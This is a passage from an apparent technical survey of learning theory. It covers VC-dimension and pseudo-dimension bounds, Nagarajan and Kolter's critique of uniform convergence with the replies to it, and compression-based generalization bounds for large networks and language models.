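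Suppose the network could match each of these functions with an error below 0.05. Its output would be above 0.05 at the center of every cube with a bump and below 0.05 at the center of every other cube. With its output thresholded at 0.05, the network would therefore shatter the 9.8 million centers. But its VC dimension is at most 3.86 million, so for at least one of these functions, every setting of the weights has an error of at least 0.05 somewhere.

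Dmitry Yarotsky used this argument in 2017 for functions whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1. The bumps can then have a height of order N^(−s) on a grid with N points per axis, so approximating all such functions to within ε requires a VC dimension of order ε^(−d/s). Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order W², whatever its depth, W must be at least of order ε^(−d/(2s)). If the depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε), W must be at least of order ε^(−d/s), up to logarithmic factors. The argument doesn't involve data, so it holds even when the same VC dimension gives vacuous generalization bounds.

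Ni and colleagues applied the argument to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which have an adjustable one-variable function on each connection instead of a fixed activation function in each unit. Earlier work had found that KANs avoid the usual exponential cost of many inputs on certain targets. Ni and colleagues convert a KAN whose one-variable functions are splines, meaning curves made of polynomial pieces, into an ordinary network with activation max(0, x)^k. If the KAN has P parameters, the ordinary network has at most of order P². Yarotsky's argument applies to the ordinary network, so P must be at least of order

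(ε₀/ε)^(d/(4s))

for any ε below a fixed ε₀ that does not depend on d. With s = 1 and ε a tenth of ε₀, every four additional inputs multiply this minimum by ten. Ni and colleagues conclude that the favorable results came from the structure of the targets. Squaring the parameter count halves the exponent, so the true cost may be higher.

The bump argument concerns the largest error over all inputs, but a network could miss many narrow bumps and still have a small average error. Achour and colleagues handle average errors by counting functions. If a network class approximates every target to within ε, then targets 3ε apart must have approximations at least ε apart. The class must therefore contain at least as many functions ε apart as there are targets 3ε apart. The fat-shattering dimension, which is never larger than the pseudo-dimension, limits how many such functions the class can contain.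 Achour and colleagues find that, for ReLU networks, approximating smooth functions with a small average error is no easier than approximating them with a small error at every input.

### Tuning an algorithm from examples

Many algorithms have settings that someone must choose. A solver for integer programs, for example, can take very different amounts of time depending on which extra constraints it adds. Cheng, Khalife and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Algorithm Selection Using Neural Networks*, describe the general approach of collecting typical problems and picking the settings with the best average score on them. Each choice of settings defines a function from problems to scores, so the earlier bound for average losses applies with scores in place of losses. If scores lie between 0 and B and these functions have pseudo-dimension V, a gap of at most ε for all settings takes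 a number of sampled problems of order

(B/ε)² · (V·ln(B/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The pseudo-dimension suits this purpose because there are usually few settings, and the scores jump as the settings change. In *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026) tune a version of gradient descent that adds random noise to each step and averages the predictions from the last few steps. For k settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of regularization, and a model with p parameters, they prove a pseudo-dimension of order p·k·log p under convexity assumptions.

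The proof uses the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem with the k settings as variables. The factor of p comes from the number of computation steps, which the theorem's logarithm turns into a factor and which typically grows in proportion to p. For classification, the proof treats the softmax function as hardware computes it, using polynomial pieces, so the exponential is not an obstacle.

Each example is now an entire learning task. With p = 100, k = 2 and scores between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.1 would require about 212,000 tasks if all the unspecified constants were 1. The bound therefore describes how the number of tasks needed grows with the number of settings, but it is probably far too pessimistic for deciding how many to collect.

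### Where uniform convergence can fail

Networks with many more parameters than examples can fit random labels, so parameter counting cannot explain why they generalize when trained on real data. The usual response is to restrict the class to networks like those that training finds, for example by limiting their norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that even this restriction can fail to explain generalization.

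Nagarajan and Kolter first measured how norm-based bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, so the bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls by 70% and the bounds grow more than sixfold. By contrast, a VC bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With larger batches, the norm-based bounds behaved better.

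Their theoretical example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is 1 or −1, and the signal is 2y·u for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sums the training inputs multiplied by their labels.

Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 toward the correct answer and the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 1, so the classifier errs on about 3 new inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the weights also contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about 32 toward the correct answer, for a total score of about 36.

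Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a new sample S′. The signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes about −32, so the classifier gets all 1,000 inputs wrong. Yet S′ is exactly as likely to occur as the original sample S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

As a result, uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound here. Suppose a bound may fail for one sample in twenty. Then it must hold for both S and S′ for at least nine out of ten samples S. It must therefore apply to the classifier trained on S when we evaluate it on S′, where its error is 1 although its true error is almost 0. The bound has to be close to 1 even if the class contains only classifiers that this algorithm produces and whose true errors are tiny. The Rademacher bound from the discussion of margins has the same problem, because the weight vector has length 6√n, which makes the bound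 about 2 for any n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on inputs with 1,000 coordinates. One class lay on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, which was as likely to be drawn as the original.

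Nagarajan and Kolter point out limits to these results. The bound fails because the error on S′ is far above the true error, while a generalization bound only needs to rule out a sample error far below it. A one-sided bound could avoid this failure, but they write that standard techniques are two-sided, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation. Training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay, could also avoid the problem.

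### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Setting the noise weights in the linear example to zero leaves a classifier with only a few parameters and a good bound. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) builds a general method on replacing a classifier with a surrogate like this one. The original classifier's gap equals the surrogate's gap, plus the difference between their true errors, plus the difference between their training errors. Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the surrogate's gap.

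In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on the training inputs with every bit flipped. With n training inputs, the class of classifiers the algorithm can return has a VC dimension of at least n, and uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate averages the classifiers the algorithm would return if the first k bits of each training input were redrawn at random, which spreads each mistake over 2^k strings. With 60,000 examples, strings of 100 bits and k = 30, their bound on the expected gap is below 0.001. But building the surrogate requires knowing the true distribution and labeling rule, so the bound explains why this classifier generalizes but can't be used to certify one trained on real data.

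Another approach lets the class depend on the sample. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, review bounds that cover only the weights the optimizer passes through during training. These bounds have the form

√((complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + log(1/δ)) / n).

The bound for S no longer has to cover networks trained on other samples, but the second term adds a penalty for choosing the class after seeing the data. This term is infinite for a deterministic algorithm, such as the single gradient step above, when the data are continuous. Some recent results replace it with an assumption that changing a few examples barely changes the path. The survey's summary of Nagarajan and Kolter, that every uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, is stronger than what they proved for their examples.

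Cherkassky and Lee defend VC theory itself in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022). In double descent, test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. They report that VC bounds predict this pattern for simplified networks whose VC dimension they can estimate. They attribute the second fall to networks fitting the data perfectly with small weights. This is closer to a norm-based explanation than to parameter counting, because W keeps growing throughout. This explanation also would not help in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, where the weights grow with n.

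### Bounds below 1 for large networks

Lei and Xie's bound is below 1 for very wide networks with one hidden layer, while Li and Xu's pointwise dimension still gives vacuous values for deep ones. The most successful bounds for large models measure how short a description of the network can be. If a code fixed before training describes a network in ℓ bits, we can give that network a share 2^(−ℓ) of the failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

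√((ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that can be encoded in 8,000 bits has a generalization gap of at most 0.22. A short code exists only if the trained network has a lot of regularity, so this bound can be smaller for a network trained on real labels than for one trained on random labels.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses language models by describing how to train them. A student model generates candidate training batches from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher model, trained on real data, selects one. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its index. Anyone with the code can repeat the training without the teacher. When the student and teacher nearly agree, each selection takes very few bits, so the length of the code depends on what the student learns and not on its number of parameters.

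For language models trained with the most efficient balance of parameters and data, Qiu and colleagues measured code lengths of about 1 bit per parameter. The best methods that round the weights after training need up to 4. A common rule for this balance is 20 training tokens per parameter. If tokens were independent examples, the formula above would then give a gap of 0.13 times the range of the loss at 1 bit per parameter and 0.26 at 4 bits. This is only a rough illustration, because tokens in a text are not independent. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and these bounds improve as models and datasets grow together. At a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter codes, the opposite of what parameter counting would predict.

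The guarantee, however, covers the student, not the teacher. Most such results have a similar restriction. Compression bounds apply to the compressed network, and PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to the average error of a network with random weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds only the choice of a prompt for a language model whose weights stay fixed. Even this bound can be vacuous when data are scarce. For a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound on the gap is 1.65 with 200 examples if all prompts are weighted equally. If a prior distribution gives the chosen prompt a probability of e^(−50), the bound is 0.36.

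*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of the original network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. Whenever the network misclassifies an input, either the surrogate also misclassifies it or the two disagree, so the network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error, and estimating the disagreement requires only unlabeled data that neither model saw in training. Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, and their bounds were much tighter than earlier bounds for the unmodified network.

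When there is enough labeled data to set some aside, a held-out test set gives a simpler bound. With 10,000 labeled examples not used in training, the true error is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.013 above the measured error, for a network of any size. Compression bounds are therefore most useful for explaining why a network generalizes, or when every labeled example is needed for training.

| Purpose | Bound | What to measure | Typical failure |
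|---|---|---|---|
| Choose how a regression network should grow with n | Pseudo-dimension divided by n | W, L, n and the smoothness of the target | Slow rates with many inputs, and constants too large for a certificate |
| Prove that small networks cannot approximate a class | Upper bound on the VC dimension | W, L, the number of inputs and their smoothness | Covers only the hardest functions in the class |
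| Tune an algorithm's settings | Pseudo-dimension of the scores | Number of settings, range of scores, number of sampled problems | New problems differ from the sampled ones |
| Compare trained networks of similar depth | Norms and margins | Weight norms, distance from initialization, margins | Can grow with depth and with n |
| Certify a large trained network | Compression or PAC-Bayes | Code length or KL divergence, and the modified network's training error | Covers only the modified network, unless unlabeled data link it to the original |
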